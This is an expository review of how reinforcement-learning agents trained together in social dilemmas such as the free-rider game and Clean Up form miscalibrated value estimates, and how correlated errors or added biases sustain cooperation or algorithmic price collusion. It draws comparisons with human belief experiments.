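# Miscalibrated beliefs in multi-agent reinforcement learning on social dilemmas

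## Social dilemmas, joint training and what counts as a wrong belief

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that led to more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at the same time in one environment. Researchers often choose environments that are social dilemmas, in which each agent does better by defecting whatever the others do, or is at least strongly tempted to defect, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Overfishing and public services that people can use without paying both have this structure.

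Agents trained together estimate how much an action is worth, what a partner will do next, or how fast a stock of fish regrows. These estimates can be wrong in a consistent direction. There is only indirect evidence on whether agents that learn together develop such false beliefs, and whether these beliefs help or hurt cooperation. No published study seems to track the accuracy of agents' beliefs through joint training across the standard dilemmas, so an answer has to draw on the mathematics of learning rules, simulations, evolutionary models, and experiments that ask people or language models what they expect.

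### The free-rider game

Alice and Bob each hold 2 dollars. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to put the money into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, somewhere between 1 and 2, and the two of them split it equally whether or not both paid in. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, use this game as their simplest model of how pricing algorithms come to collude. Paying in is cooperation and keeping the money is defection. Alice's payoffs are:

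| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2g | g |
| Alice defects | 2 + g | 2 |

Alice and Bob each have 2 dollars, which they can keep or pay into a pool that is multiplied by g and split equally. If both pay in, each gets 2g. If only one does, that player gets g and the other ends up with 2 + g. Whether Bob cooperates by paying in or defects by keeping his money, Alice earns 2 − g more by defecting, and the same holds for Bob. When g is between 1 and 2, each player therefore does better by defecting, although both would earn more if both cooperated than if both defected. With g = 1.8, a value that recurs in simulations, the payoffs are 3.6 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, 1.8 for a lone cooperator and 3.8 for a lone defector. A player then gains only 0.2 a round by defecting, but each earns 1.6 less if both defect than if both cooperate.

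"Cooperate" here means acting in the players' joint interest, which may not be in anyone else's. If Alice and Bob are two firms, cooperation may mean keeping prices high at their customers' expense, which is why economists worried about cartels have done much of the work on this game.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) separates two motives for defecting. Greed is the wish to exploit a cooperator, and fear is the wish not to be the lone cooperator. The free-rider game has both, each worth 2 − g, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. The Stag Hunt has only fear. The paper's version gives 4 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 to a lone defector and 0 to a lone cooperator, so cooperating is better whenever the partner cooperates with probability above one half. A Stag Hunt player who wrongly expects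 defection will therefore defect because of that error. In a single round of the free-rider game, however, no forecast of Bob's action changes Alice's best action. False beliefs can matter there only if they concern the value of Alice's own actions, or if the game repeats and Bob's later behaviour depends on what she does now.

Real social dilemmas seldom come down to a single choice between cooperating and defecting. Leibo and colleagues therefore define a sequential social dilemma, a game played over many small steps in which cooperation and defection are patterns of behaviour. To test whether a game qualifies, a researcher picks a measure of conduct such as aggressiveness, calls agents below one threshold cooperators and agents above another defectors, plays them against each other, and checks whether the long-run payoffs have the structure of a dilemma. Two of their games, Gathering and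 Wolfpack, qualify. In Gathering, agents collect apples that grow back after a delay, and can fire a beam that removes a rival for a while. In Wolfpack, agents hunt prey, and a partner near the capture shares the reward. Both games reduce to a prisoner's dilemma, yet the same change to the agents can encourage cooperation in one and discourage it in the other.

Other environments extend the idea to larger groups. A public-goods game is like the free-rider game with more players, in which contributions to a pool grow and are shared equally among all members. A common-pool resource is a shared stock that regrows but collapses if users harvest it too fast. *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024) describes Clean Up, in which apples regrow more slowly as pollution builds up in a river. Somebody has to leave the orchard to clean the river, but everyone can eat the apples that grow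 back. The paper shows that the core of the game fits into a two-by-two table with the actions "clean" and "eat", though the full game also lets players take turns or divide the river into territories. Commons Harvest, a harvesting game, belongs to the same family.

### How the agents learn

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. Many algorithms arrive at a policy by way of Q-values, which are running estimates of the long-run reward of taking each action, with later rewards counting for less. In the free-rider game an algorithm without memory needs two of them, one for cooperating and one for defecting. After each round it corrects the Q-value of the action it took and leaves the other alone:

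new Q(a) = Q(a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q − Q(a) ]

Here r is the payoff just received, and max Q is the larger of the two current Q-values. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future payoffs count, and the learning rate α sets how far one round moves the estimate. In most rounds the algorithm picks the action with the higher Q-value, but in a small share of rounds, ε, it picks at random so that it keeps learning about both. Suppose Alice's algorithm has a Q-value of 30 for cooperating and 28 for defecting, with g = 1.8, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, as in one of Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations. It cooperates. If Bob cooperates too, the bracket is 3.6 + 27 − 30 = 0.6 and the estimate for cooperating rises to 30.03. If Bob defects, the bracket is 1.8 + 27 − 30 = −1.2 and the estimate falls to 29.94.

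Alice's payoffs depend on Bob's action as well as her own, but Q-learning estimates them as a function of her action only. Banchio and Mantegazza therefore call Q-learning misspecified in a game. If Bob's behaviour stayed fixed, Q-learning would still converge on Alice's best response to it, but this is no longer guaranteed when Bob is also learning.

Each agent treats the others as part of its environment, which keeps changing because the others keep learning. Researchers call this difficulty non-stationarity. In the deep-learning version that Leibo and colleagues use, a neural network replaces the table and trains on a stored batch of past experience, by default 100,000 steps, from which old data gradually drop out. An agent therefore learns partly from how its partner used to play. No agent reasons about how another learns, which Leibo and colleagues present as a deliberate simplification,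 a form of bounded rationality. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) lists non-stationarity among the field's main obstacles and reports that independent learners perform worse because they ignore it. The survey also cites work in which the constant change helps agents escape dead ends.

Self-play is a special case in which the agent trains against copies of itself. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) analyses a version in which a single table of Q-values chooses actions for both players. The table has one step of memory, so the value of cooperating can depend on what both players did in the previous round. The partner's policy still changes during training, but it changes together with the learner's.

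### Three kinds of belief, and whether they are beliefs at all

A belief here is any estimate, inside an agent or elicited from it, that can be compared with a fact. Value estimates, such as Q-values, predict the reward an action will lead to. An opponent model predicts another agent's actions or learning, whether or not that agent is an enemy. Estimates of the environment cover quantities such as the regrowth rate of a fishery or the number of apples left. An agent may be accurate about one of these and badly wrong about another. For example, a fishing agent that predicts its rivals perfectly can still destroy the stock if it overestimates how fast fish breed.

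One objection to attributing wrong beliefs to the agents in this literature is that most are model-free, meaning that they learn which actions bring reward without modeling the world or the other players. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) describes them as learning by trial and error without having or acquiring a world model, though its title credits them with something like the fast, habitual side of human thought. On a strict view, such an agent has only dispositions, such as a tendency to cooperate or not to, and a disposition cannot be false.

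For Q-learners the objection seems too strong. A Q-value has a definition: it estimates the discounted sum of rewards that will follow an action under a given policy. That sum is a fact about the game and the players, and the number either comes close to it or does not. Nor does the comparison require the agent to understand anything. It is even possible to work out what a Q-value implies about the partner. Set γ to 0, so that only the current round counts, and let p be the probability that Bob cooperates. Cooperating is then worth g(1 + p) to Alice, and defecting is worth 2 + gp. With g = 1.8, a Q-value of 3.24 for cooperating implies p = 0.8, and a Q-value of 2.36 for defecting implies p = 0.2. Alice's table can contain both numbers at once. Her algorithm then behaves as though Bob cooperated four times in five when she does and once in five when she does not, even though Bob moves without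 seeing her choice. (Banchio and Mantegazza trace cooperation between Q-learners to errors of roughly this form, correlated across the two agents.)

Economists have begun to attribute beliefs to learners in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (2025), which models household saving, refers to "implicit beliefs embedded in learned value functions" and calls recovering them a promising direction for future work.

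Part of the objection still holds. A Q-value combines a forecast of the partner's behaviour with the rules of the game and the agent's own future behaviour, so we can't tell from an error in it which of these was wrong. Some algorithms adjust the policy directly and may keep no value estimate. Claims about what those agents believe need another basis, such as evidence from inside the network.

### Wrong compared with what

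An estimate is miscalibrated if it differs systematically in one direction from a stated fact. For a thermometer, that fact is the actual temperature. In joint training, there are at least three facts to which an estimate could be compared, and the same estimate can be miscalibrated relative to one but not another.

Alice's beliefs can be judged against Bob's current policy. If Bob currently cooperates with some fixed probability and ignores the past, correct Q-values for Alice would put defecting above cooperating by exactly 2 − g, whatever that probability is, because the future term in the update is the same for both actions. With g = 1.8, the gap should be 0.2. An agent with a higher Q-value for cooperating has the ranking backwards, and we can detect this error without knowing how often Bob cooperates.

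Bob is also learning, so if Alice defects steadily, his estimates will shift until he defects too. Suppose he would otherwise keep cooperating, and that once he switches he never goes back. Permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 to Alice. If she defects, she earns 3.8 a round until Bob switches and 2 a round afterwards. The discounted total is less than 36 if he switches within 20 rounds and slightly more than 36 if he takes 21 or longer. The estimate that cooperating is worth more than defecting is therefore false if Bob's current policy is held fixed, but true if he learns to defect within 20 rounds. Whether a cooperative Q-learner's estimate counts as wrong depends on which comparison one makes. The Q-learner makes neither calculation, so its estimate can be correct about a learning Bob only by luck.

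Self-play makes it harder to say which beliefs are wrong, because the agents' Q-values affect the rewards they are meant to predict. Q-values are self-consistent if they correctly predict the rewards that follow when everyone acts on them. Bertrand and colleagues identify three self-consistent policies for the repeated game with one step of memory. One always defects. Another, called Pavlov or win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates whenever both players did the same thing in the last round. The third, grim trigger, cooperates only after mutual cooperation. Pavlov is self-consistent only if exploration is rare and the discount factor γ exceeds a threshold, which in the free-rider game is (2 − g)/(2g − 2), or 0.125 at g = 1.8. With γ = 0.9 and exploration close to zero, the Q-value of cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation is 36 in the Pavlov table and 19.8 in the always-defect table. Each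 value is accurate if both players otherwise follow that table's policy. An agent that moves from one table to the other changes the rewards as well as its estimates of them, so it would be odd to describe the move simply as correcting or making a mistake.

The rules of the game provide the most stable standard for judging beliefs. A fishery's growth rate or the multiplier g stays fixed while the agents learn, so an estimate that differs from it is simply wrong. But agents rarely observe these quantities directly. They see harvests and payoffs, which also depend on every agent's actions.

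The right standard for judging an agent's beliefs depends on the purpose. The other agents' current policy suits questions about how the agent learns, since its recent data reflect that policy. Their eventual response matters more when deciding whether to release the agent among others that adapt. A study that reports its agents were "overoptimistic" must state which standard it used.

### Measuring the error

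The direct way to test value estimates is to let the agent act, add up the discounted rewards that follow, average over many runs, and subtract the result from the Q-value. An average difference well above zero means overoptimism. In a game, the experimenter must also decide whether to freeze the partners during the runs, which tests the estimates against the partners' current policies, or let them keep learning. Banchio and Mantegazza make a similar comparison mathematically, between the Q-values their learners settle on and the long-run values of permanent mutual cooperation and permanent mutual defection, which are 36 and 20 in the running example. They find that when exploration is rare enough, both Q-values can settle at the same level between the two. By the 2 − g gap test this is a small error, but the finding comes from a mathematical approximation of the learning process, which they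 check against simulations, and not from measuring the returns that agents actually collected.

Predictions about a partner need a different measure, because the outcome is a yes or a no and the prediction is a probability. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the two, with 1 standing for "cooperated" and 0 for "defected", so a perfect score is 0. Suppose Alice gives Bob an 80% chance of cooperating in each of ten rounds, and he cooperates in five. Each cooperative round adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 to her total and each defection adds (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64, so her score is (5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.64)/10 = 0.34. If she had said 50% every time, she would have scored 0.25. The difference of 0.09 is the square of her bias, 0.3. The remaining 0.25 arises because she didn't distinguish the rounds in which Bob cooperated from those in which he defected. A bad score alone therefore doesn't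 prove miscalibration, because a forecaster with no bias can still score 0.25 against a partner who is hard to predict.

If the true probability of an event is p and a forecaster reports q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. Paying forecasters according to this score therefore gives them a reason to report what they think, at least if they care only about average earnings.

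When an agent states no forecast, researchers can look inside the network with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular fact off the network's internal activations. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) applies probes to a poker-playing transformer, the type of network behind language models, and recovers the rank of the model's hand and its equity, roughly its chance of winning. A two-layer probe did better there than a linear one. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses only linear probes, because a more expressive probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading out what the model has computed. It defines an internal belief as what a linear probe reads from the representation that feeds into the choice of action, whether or not the model uses that information.

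Probes can also hide miscalibration, because researchers train them to match the truth. If a network consistently represented a fish stock as 20% larger than it is, the probe would learn to scale the number down, and its output would look accurate. An accurate probe is therefore good evidence that a network contains the information, but much weaker evidence about whether the estimate the network itself uses is biased.

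Researchers can also ask language models directly what they believe. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses both probes and direct questions in a small grid world with a key and a door, to estimate where the agent believes it is, whether it believes it has the key and whether it believes the door is open. The study asks the questions in separate passes through the model and analyses the answers separately from the probe results, which seems prudent, since an answer need not reflect the state that drove the action. A stronger check is to change the belief and see whether behaviour changes. *TriEx* (2026) has language models play poker against opponents whose strategies are known and fixed, and lets the models keep notes on each opponent's tendencies. When the study altered those notes, the models' decisions shifted. Fixed opponents also mean that the correct beliefs about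 them don't change during play, but they rule out joint training. All four of these studies concern transformers or language models in games or grid worlds, not agents that learn a social dilemma together from scratch.

### How accurate people are

Human players provide a standard of comparison, because economists have asked people playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma what they expect and paid them for accuracy. The larger part of *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2021) measured the round-by-round expectations of 302 subjects. Each player earned 51 points if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 63 and the cooperator 22. Some subjects played matches of exactly eight rounds. For the others, each match continued after every round with probability 7/8, so it also lasted eight rounds on average but had no known end. Subjects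 were told nothing about beliefs during the first four matches, in case the question changed how they played. In every round after that, they chose an action and then, before seeing the result, stated the chance from 0 to 100 that the other player was cooperating. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a fixed prize, a rule that makes honesty the best policy even for risk-averse people.

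On average, subjects' beliefs were very accurate. In the later matches, the mean belief was within one percentage point of the actual cooperation rate in the eight-round game, and about two points off over the first eight rounds of the open-ended game. Subjects also anticipated the effect of a final round. After seven straight rounds of mutual cooperation, they put the chance of cooperation in round eight below 60% if they knew it was the last round, and above 95% if it was not.

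The errors cluster in particular rounds. In the open-ended game, people were too pessimistic in round one, by 11 points. In the eight-round game, they were too optimistic near the end, by 9.5 points in round seven. Experience reduced many of the other large errors but not these two. Pairs that had cooperated without a break expected cooperation to drop from round six to round seven, but predicted only about 60% of the drop.

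Aoyagi and colleagues then sorted subjects by the strategy that best fitted their play and estimated what each group believed about everyone else's strategies. Most groups underestimated how often others used less cooperative strategies than their own. The most common type in the eight-round game cooperated as long as the partner did, but defected from round seven onwards. These players assigned all probability to strategies that cooperated at least as long as their own, but strategies that defected from round six or from the start accounted for more than a fifth of play. These figures depend on the assumption that subjects update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and some of the groups are small, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the individual percentages.

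For about 80% of subjects in the eight-round game, the best reply to their own beliefs involved more cooperation than the best reply to the real population. Slight overoptimism about the last rounds weakened the case for defecting early, and cooperation broke down slowly in a game where standard theory predicts none. The mistake also reduced earnings only slightly, as the most common type earned 97% of what the best available strategy would have earned. In the open-ended game, subjects were instead too pessimistic at the start, and Aoyagi and colleagues suggest that this may be part of the reason payoffs fell short of what full cooperation would have brought. Among people, then, small errors in belief can support or hinder cooperation, depending on their direction and when they occur.

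Gill and Rosokha (2020), in *Beliefs, learning, and personality in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, asked about whole strategies instead of single moves. Their 394 subjects each played 25 matches by choosing from a list of ten strategies. In the first and last match, subjects also stated how they thought other people's choices were spread over the ten, and were paid for these beliefs using a quadratic scoring rule, which has the same form as the Brier score. Before the first match they had practised only against themselves, so their opening beliefs did not come from experience of other players. Those beliefs were fairly accurate, but they changed too little with the payoff from mutual cooperation. When that payoff was low, 68% of subjects chose a strategy that defects in the first round, and subjects on the whole expected much more cooperation than they got. When it was high,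 beliefs were about right and, if anything, slightly pessimistic. Beliefs were more accurate by the final match.

In the open-ended game of Aoyagi and colleagues, some disagreements never went away. Players who punished a single defection forever believed that 80% of others did the same, while players who copied their partner's last move put that figure at 28%. When a player of each type meets the other, they cooperate throughout, so neither sees evidence that could settle which of them is right. A Q-learner is in a comparable position with an action it rarely tries, since each update corrects only the estimated value of the action taken. The comparison is limited because the human subjects had read the rules and payoffs, whereas a model-free agent starts with neither.

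The experiments also give a reason not to infer beliefs from behaviour. Among subjects who thought in round one that the other player would probably defect, 39% cooperated anyway in the open-ended game and 55% in the eight-round game. A high rate of cooperation between two trained agents is also poor evidence that either expects the other to cooperate.

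## Correlated errors in what actions seem to be worth

Q-learning updates only the estimated value of the action an agent has just taken, so the estimate for an action it rarely takes can stay wrong for a long time. When one agent learns alone in a stable environment, occasional random actions eventually correct the error. Banchio and Mantegazza show that this can fail when two agents learn together, because their errors become correlated. Two memoryless learners in the free-rider game can then cooperate through most of a long run, although each would earn more in any single round by defecting.

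They call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. Each agent's payoff depends on what both agents do, so their estimates of what each action is worth rise and fall together, even though neither agent observes the other, remembers earlier rounds or punishes anything. The agents therefore switch between cooperation and defection at nearly the same time, and Alice has little experience of rounds in which she and Bob act differently. She would need that experience to learn that defecting gives her a higher payoff. The evidence is a mathematical analysis of the learning rule, checked with simulations.

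### One cycle, step by step

The simulations paired Q-learners for various values of g, with an exploration rate ε of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9. All estimates started above the highest value that any policy could earn, which is 36 when g = 1.8. The paper gives the number of runs for each g as 100 in the text and 1,000 in a figure caption. The pairs learned to defect only when g was low. When g was high, they cooperated most of the time, with short and irregular spells of defection. This pattern was still present in the last 20,000 rounds of sample runs that lasted 100,000 rounds.

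The update rule explains the pattern. Suppose g = 1.8, both agents currently prefer to cooperate, and all the estimates are near 35.1, where they tend to settle. Each agent cooperates in 95% of rounds, since half of its random moves are also cooperation. When Alice defects while Bob cooperates, she gets 3.8, and her estimate for defecting rises by about 0.015. After enough of these rounds, that estimate exceeds her estimate for cooperating, and she switches to defecting.

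Bob now earns only 1.8 when he cooperates. Each such round lowers his estimate for cooperating by about 0.085, and because his two estimates were already close, he soon defects too. Both agents then get 2 a round, which lowers their estimates for defecting by about 0.075 each time. Their estimates for cooperating hardly change, because they now cooperate in only 5% of rounds. Defecting soon looks worse than cooperating, and both agents go back to cooperating.

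The cooperative spells last much longer than the others because the estimates move at very different speeds. One round of joint defection cancels the effect of about five successful experiments with defection. Alice experiments once every twenty rounds, so five experiments take her about a hundred rounds.

### The exploration threshold

To find out where this process leads, Banchio and Mantegazza replace it with a set of differential equations. They derive these by making the updates smaller and more frequent until the random fluctuations average out. They also assume that Alice and Bob start with identical estimates. The equations then have either one or two points where the estimates can settle.

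At one of these points both agents prefer to defect. With g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, they value defecting at 20.9 and cooperating at 20.7, and the gap of 0.2 is correct. The other point, at which they mostly cooperate, exists only if the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

When g = 1.8 the square root is one third, so the threshold is about 0.67. Researchers usually set exploration at 0.1 or lower, far below this. (Parts of the paper's commentary reverse the condition, but the formal proposition requires exploration below the threshold.)

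At the cooperative point, both agents value both actions at

[1 + g + √((g − 1)(g − 1 − εg + ε²g/2))] / (1 − γ)

In the running example this comes to (2.8 + 0.709)/0.1, or about 35.1, while defecting together forever is worth 20 and cooperating together forever is worth 36. The estimates for the two actions are tied, and the cycles of the simulation have shrunk until the agents split their time in a fixed proportion, preferring cooperation about 99% of the time. Because they sometimes move at random, they cooperate in about 94% of rounds.

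The agents thus estimate that the two actions are equally valuable, although defecting yields 0.2 more in any round. The error comes from correlation between their actions. Bob moves without seeing Alice's choice, but over the whole run he cooperates in 95% of the rounds in which she cooperates and only 84% of those in which she defects, because about an eighth of her defections fall in the brief spells when both are defecting. Bob's cooperation is worth g = 1.8 to Alice, so the difference of 11 percentage points is worth 1.8 × 0.11, or about 0.2, which cancels the gain from defecting. Alice's estimates correctly average her rewards from each action, but they mislead her because Bob cooperated less often in the rounds when she defected.

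By the same calculation, the difference in Bob's cooperation rate has to reach (2 − g)/g to offset a gain of 2 − g. Random moves weaken the correlation, so the difference cannot exceed (1 − ε)² even if the agents always change their preferences together. The threshold is the value of g at which these two expressions are equal. At the usual exploration rate of 0.1, the cooperative point exists for any g above about 1.1, though the starting estimates still decide whether the agents reach it.

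The proofs assume that both agents start with identical estimates. Without that assumption, the system has four separate estimates and behaves chaotically. When Banchio and Mantegazza gave two runs very slightly different starting values, the distance between the runs grew by 20 orders of magnitude. But in a long chaotic run, both agents' estimates stayed within about 0.1 of a tie more than 90% of the time. The predicted share of cooperation also came reasonably close to the simulations, in which the agents' estimates drift apart as soon as one agent explores and the other does not. So the mechanism probably doesn't need symmetry, but the predicted percentages are approximate.

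### Is the tie a mistake?

Alice's estimates are wrong when judged against Bob's current policy. If he kept following it, she would gain 0.2 a round by defecting, but she estimates the gain at zero.

But Bob would not go on behaving that way. Suppose Alice switches permanently to defection while both of Bob's estimates are near 35.1. Bob then gets 1.8 when he cooperates and 2 when he defects, but he would need about 3.5 a round to sustain his estimates. His estimate for whichever action he takes therefore falls, so he alternates between the two. He cooperates in slightly less than half of the rounds at first, then less and less often until he settles on defection. Alice earns about 2.8 a round early on and 2.1 in the end, compared with 3.5 if she had not switched. Her discounted return is roughly 30 if she switches and 35 if she does not.

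By this second standard, carrying on is worth about 5 more than permanent defection, but the agents value the two equally. Their estimates are too favourable to cooperation if Bob's policy stays fixed and not favourable enough if Bob learns.

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that the cooperation is a failure to learn. They prove that, in a class of symmetric games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and price competition, only strict Nash equilibria are stochastically stable. A strict Nash equilibrium is an outcome, such as mutual defection, in which any player who alone changed action would do worse. Stochastic stability means, roughly, that the process keeps returning to an outcome in the very long run despite random disturbances. On their account, agents that collude have not yet learned enough, rather than having learned a strategy for collusion,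 and heavy early exploration and the discount factor inflate their Q-values in the meantime.

The result seems to describe the very long run correctly, but it may not matter much in practice. When updates are small, a change of regime can take longer than any realistic training run. An agent that stopped training after 100,000 rounds would be deployed with the estimates it had at that point, even if further training would eventually have changed them.

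### Removing the error removes the cooperation

Banchio and Mantegazza trace the problem to uneven updating. While Alice prefers cooperation, she updates her estimate of its value 19 times as often as her estimate for defecting. They prove that the effect extends beyond Q-learning and random exploration. For a broad class of learning rules and any prisoner's dilemma, two identical learners with identical starts can settle between cooperation and defection for some range of uneven update speeds. If an agent instead updates all its estimates at the same speed, it learns the dominant action whatever algorithms the other agents use.

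Alice can update both estimates at equal speeds without acting at random if she has counterfactual feedback, meaning information about the payoff the other action would have given her. In the free-rider game she can work this out if she knows the rules, because her own payoff reveals what Bob did. She then updates both estimates after every round. Defecting would always have given her 0.2 more than cooperating, and the rest of the update is the same for both actions. With a learning rate of 0.05, her estimate for defecting minus her estimate for cooperating therefore moves 5% of the way towards 0.2 each round, whatever Bob does. If she starts with 30 for cooperating and 28 for defecting, she prefers defecting after 47 rounds and never changes back.

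Once both agents learn in this way, each earns about 2.1 a round instead of 3.5. The feedback makes their estimates accurate for a single deviation against the partner's present behaviour, but it contains no information about how the partner will respond later. Alice's owner would not gain by installing the correction in her alone, because Bob would learn to defect against her and she would end up with the same 2.1.

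Simulated markets show the same pattern. Banchio and Mantegazza analyse a simple case in which two firms with no costs each charge either 0.5 or 2. Each earns 1 if both charge the high price and 0.625 if both charge the low one. If one firm undercuts the other, it earns 1.25 and its rival earns nothing. Firms that update only their estimate of what the price they just charged is worth can settle on the high price, because nearly all their experience of it comes from periods when the rival charged it too. If they update their estimates for both prices every time, learning can settle only where they value the low price at 0.625 and the high price at zero.

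The analysis accounts for earlier simulations by the economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in which two firms with a unit cost of 2 chose among 100 prices up to 10. The competitive prices are about 2.03 and 2.13. Prices ended up above the competitive level when firms updated their estimate of what a price was worth only for the price they had charged, but not when they updated the estimates for every price.

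Banchio and Mantegazza also found this effect in simulated advertising auctions, where two advertisers choose which of three keywords to bid on. One keyword suits the first advertiser, one suits the second, and the third is neutral. Bidding on all three is the dominant strategy, and more than half of 50 runs with random starting estimates ended there. In 18 runs, though, each advertiser learned to avoid the other's keyword, which doubled their expected payoffs from 0.3 to 0.6 a round. Occasionally one advertiser learned that it could profit by bidding on the rival's keyword. The other then unintentionally retaliated by returning to all three, and both payoffs dropped. Their estimates for splitting the market stayed high throughout, and they went back to it together. The effect therefore doesn't require optimistic starting estimates, but it appeared in only about a third of the runs with random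 ones.

An auctioneer can supply the missing counterfactuals without publishing everyone's bids. It only has to tell each bidder what outcomes its other possible bids would have produced. Google's display-advertising auctions already report the minimum bid that would have won, which is all the feedback needed when only one item is for sale.

High prices can have causes other than coupling. The pricing agents in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) sustained high prices by punishing deviations. Dou and colleagues (2025) find both routes to collusion in a financial market with trading algorithms. In some conditions, the algorithms' behaviour resembles a strategy that threatens to end cooperation if the price strays too far. When there is a lot of noise trading, or when prices are highly efficient, no such strategy can sustain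 collusion among rational traders. The algorithms still collude, which Dou and colleagues attribute to a self-confirming bias in learning. These conditions provide stronger evidence for the role of error because the theory rules out the usual strategic explanation.

### Adding a bias on purpose

Banchio and Mantegazza's learners keep returning to cooperation because their estimate of its value stays high. If that estimate starts low, the same learning rule can keep agents in mutual defection. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, calls this a Q-trap.

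Compte first illustrates it with one learner and a programmed partner that has a good state and a bad state. In one version, cooperating yields 2 in the good state and −0.5 in the bad one, and defecting yields 1 in either. The partner is more likely to enter the bad state if the agent defects, and returns to the good one only if the agent cooperates. An agent that always cooperated would earn about 1.58 a round. Q-learners that began by defecting in the bad state earned between 0.88 and 1.05 across twelve combinations of learning speed and exploration. They cannot observe the state, and an isolated attempt at cooperation usually yields 1.5 less than defecting would, so defecting appears better. The benefit of cooperating comes later, if they keep doing it, and Q-learning doesn't properly credit that benefit to the action that caused it.

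Two learners can trap each other in a similar way. Compte uses a prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 2.5 to a lone defector and −0.5 to a lone cooperator. Each pair started with slightly higher estimates for defecting. With a learning rate of 0.1, no pair escaped mutual defection within 10,000 rounds at any exploration rate from 0.025 to 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5 and exploration of 0.1, 92% of pairs escaped at some point, but they cooperated jointly in only 16% of rounds.

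Compte then lets each player add a fixed bonus, b, to the Q-value of cooperating when choosing an action. The agent cooperates if

Q(cooperate) + b > Q(defect)

The Q-values are on the scale of a single round's payoff, so a bonus of 0.02 is 2% of the payoff from mutual defection. The Q-values leave out the fact that cooperating now can make the partner more cooperative later, and the bonus compensates for this. It makes it easier for the agents to return to cooperation and shortens the disorganised spells in which their moves don't match. Each player picks the bonus that gives it the highest long-run payoff given the other's bonus, as a company might by testing two versions of its bidding software. An equilibrium is a pair of bonuses where neither player can gain by changing its own bonus.

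In the game with fast learning, if only one player adopts a bonus of 0.04, its payoff rises from 1.16 to 1.45. The other player gains more, reaching 1.56, and joint cooperation rises from 16% to 50% of rounds. If the bonus is 0.08, the other player learns to defect in about three-quarters of rounds, and the payoff of the player with the bonus falls to 0.5. An owner therefore gains from correcting the Q-values a little, but loses more by correcting them too much.

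How much bias remains depends on the game and the learning speed. In the table, a payoff of 1 corresponds to permanent mutual defection and 2 to permanent mutual cooperation.

| Setting | Payoff without a bonus | Equilibrium bonuses | Payoff in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.5, 10,000 rounds | 1.16 | 0.04 or 0.06 | 1.74 or 1.81 |
| Learning rate 0.5, 100,000 rounds | 1.20 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 1.68 or 1.77 |
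| Learning rate 0.1, 100,000 rounds | 1.00 | 0 or 0.06 | 1.00 or 1.90 |
| Learning rate 0.5, 100,000 rounds, lone cooperator gets 0.5 | 1.83 | 0 | 1.83 |

In the first row, both players cooperate in 74% of rounds at one equilibrium and 81% at the other. The last two rows show cases where a bias doesn't spread. When learning is slow, a player that adopts a bonus alone can't get the pair out of the trap, so it is also an equilibrium for neither player to have a bonus. When a lone cooperator loses less, learners without a bonus already escape the trap and do well over a long run, and a bonus would mainly expose a player to exploitation.

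Compte's experiments with random payoffs test the idea that correlation matters. Each agent received either a high or a low payoff, with the odds depending on how many of the two cooperated. Learners without a bonus cooperated jointly in 23% of rounds when both had the same luck in each round, but in only 8% when their luck was independent. Shared luck moves both agents' estimates in the same direction, so they sometimes abandon defection together. With independent luck, one agent often switches to cooperation while the other is still defecting, gets a poor payoff and goes back. Suitable bonuses removed most of the disadvantage of independent luck, bringing equilibrium payoffs to between 1.56 and 1.88, almost the same as with shared luck.

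The bonus also raised prices in a simulated duopoly with seven possible prices. Without it, firms charged the lowest price, which is the competitive one, 60% of the time and earned about 2.25 each. With equilibrium bonuses, they earned about 3 each. Each firm would earn 1.97 if both always charged the competitive price and 3.53 if both charged the best joint price.

These results suggest that the cooperation Banchio and Mantegazza found need not vanish as soon as owners try to improve their software. If the owners can adjust only this one setting, they often have an incentive to make their agents more cooperative. The evidence is limited to that choice, and Compte assumes that players find the best bonus without modeling how they search for it. Banchio and Mantegazza also leave open what a more sophisticated player could gain by exploiting agents like these.

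### Learners with memory and deep networks

Recent work has moved from memoryless agents to agents that remember the previous round. Meylahn and Schafer (2026) study such agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they never stop exploring. Because the agents do not settle on one strategy, Meylahn and Schafer examine what fraction of the time they spend on cooperative ones. They derive a boundary that predicts when cooperative strategies can take up most of that time, and extensive simulations support the prediction. This extends the finding that cooperation comes and goes, but the learners still keep a table of Q-values.

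Bertrand and colleagues also report experiments in which their results extend beyond tabular learners to a broader class of deep learning algorithms. However, those results concern agents with memory that learn the Pavlov policy in self-play, and a Pavlov player responds to a partner's defection by defecting in the next round. The December 2025 version of the paper distinguishes this kind of cooperation from cooperation among agents with limited memory, which can arise without any credible deterrent. The experiments therefore show that deep learners can cooperate in a dilemma, but they are not evidence that spontaneous coupling causes the cooperation.

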